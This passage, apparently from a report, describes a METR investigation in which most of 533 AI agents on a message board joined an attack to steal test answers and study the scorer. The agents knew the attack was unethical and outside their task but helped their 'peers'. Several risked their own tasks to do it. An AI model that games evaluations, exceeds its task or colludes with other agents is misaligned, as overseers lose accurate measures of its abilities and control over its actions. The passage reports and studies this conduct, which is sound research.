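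Individual agents may also have had motives different from the one behind the project. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each wanted only to pass.

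Stealing answers and studying the scorer are both ways to pass a test, so knowing which one the agents were attempting does not explain why they tried to pass. They might have wanted a high score for its own sake, or training might have left them with a habit of persisting at any task. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.
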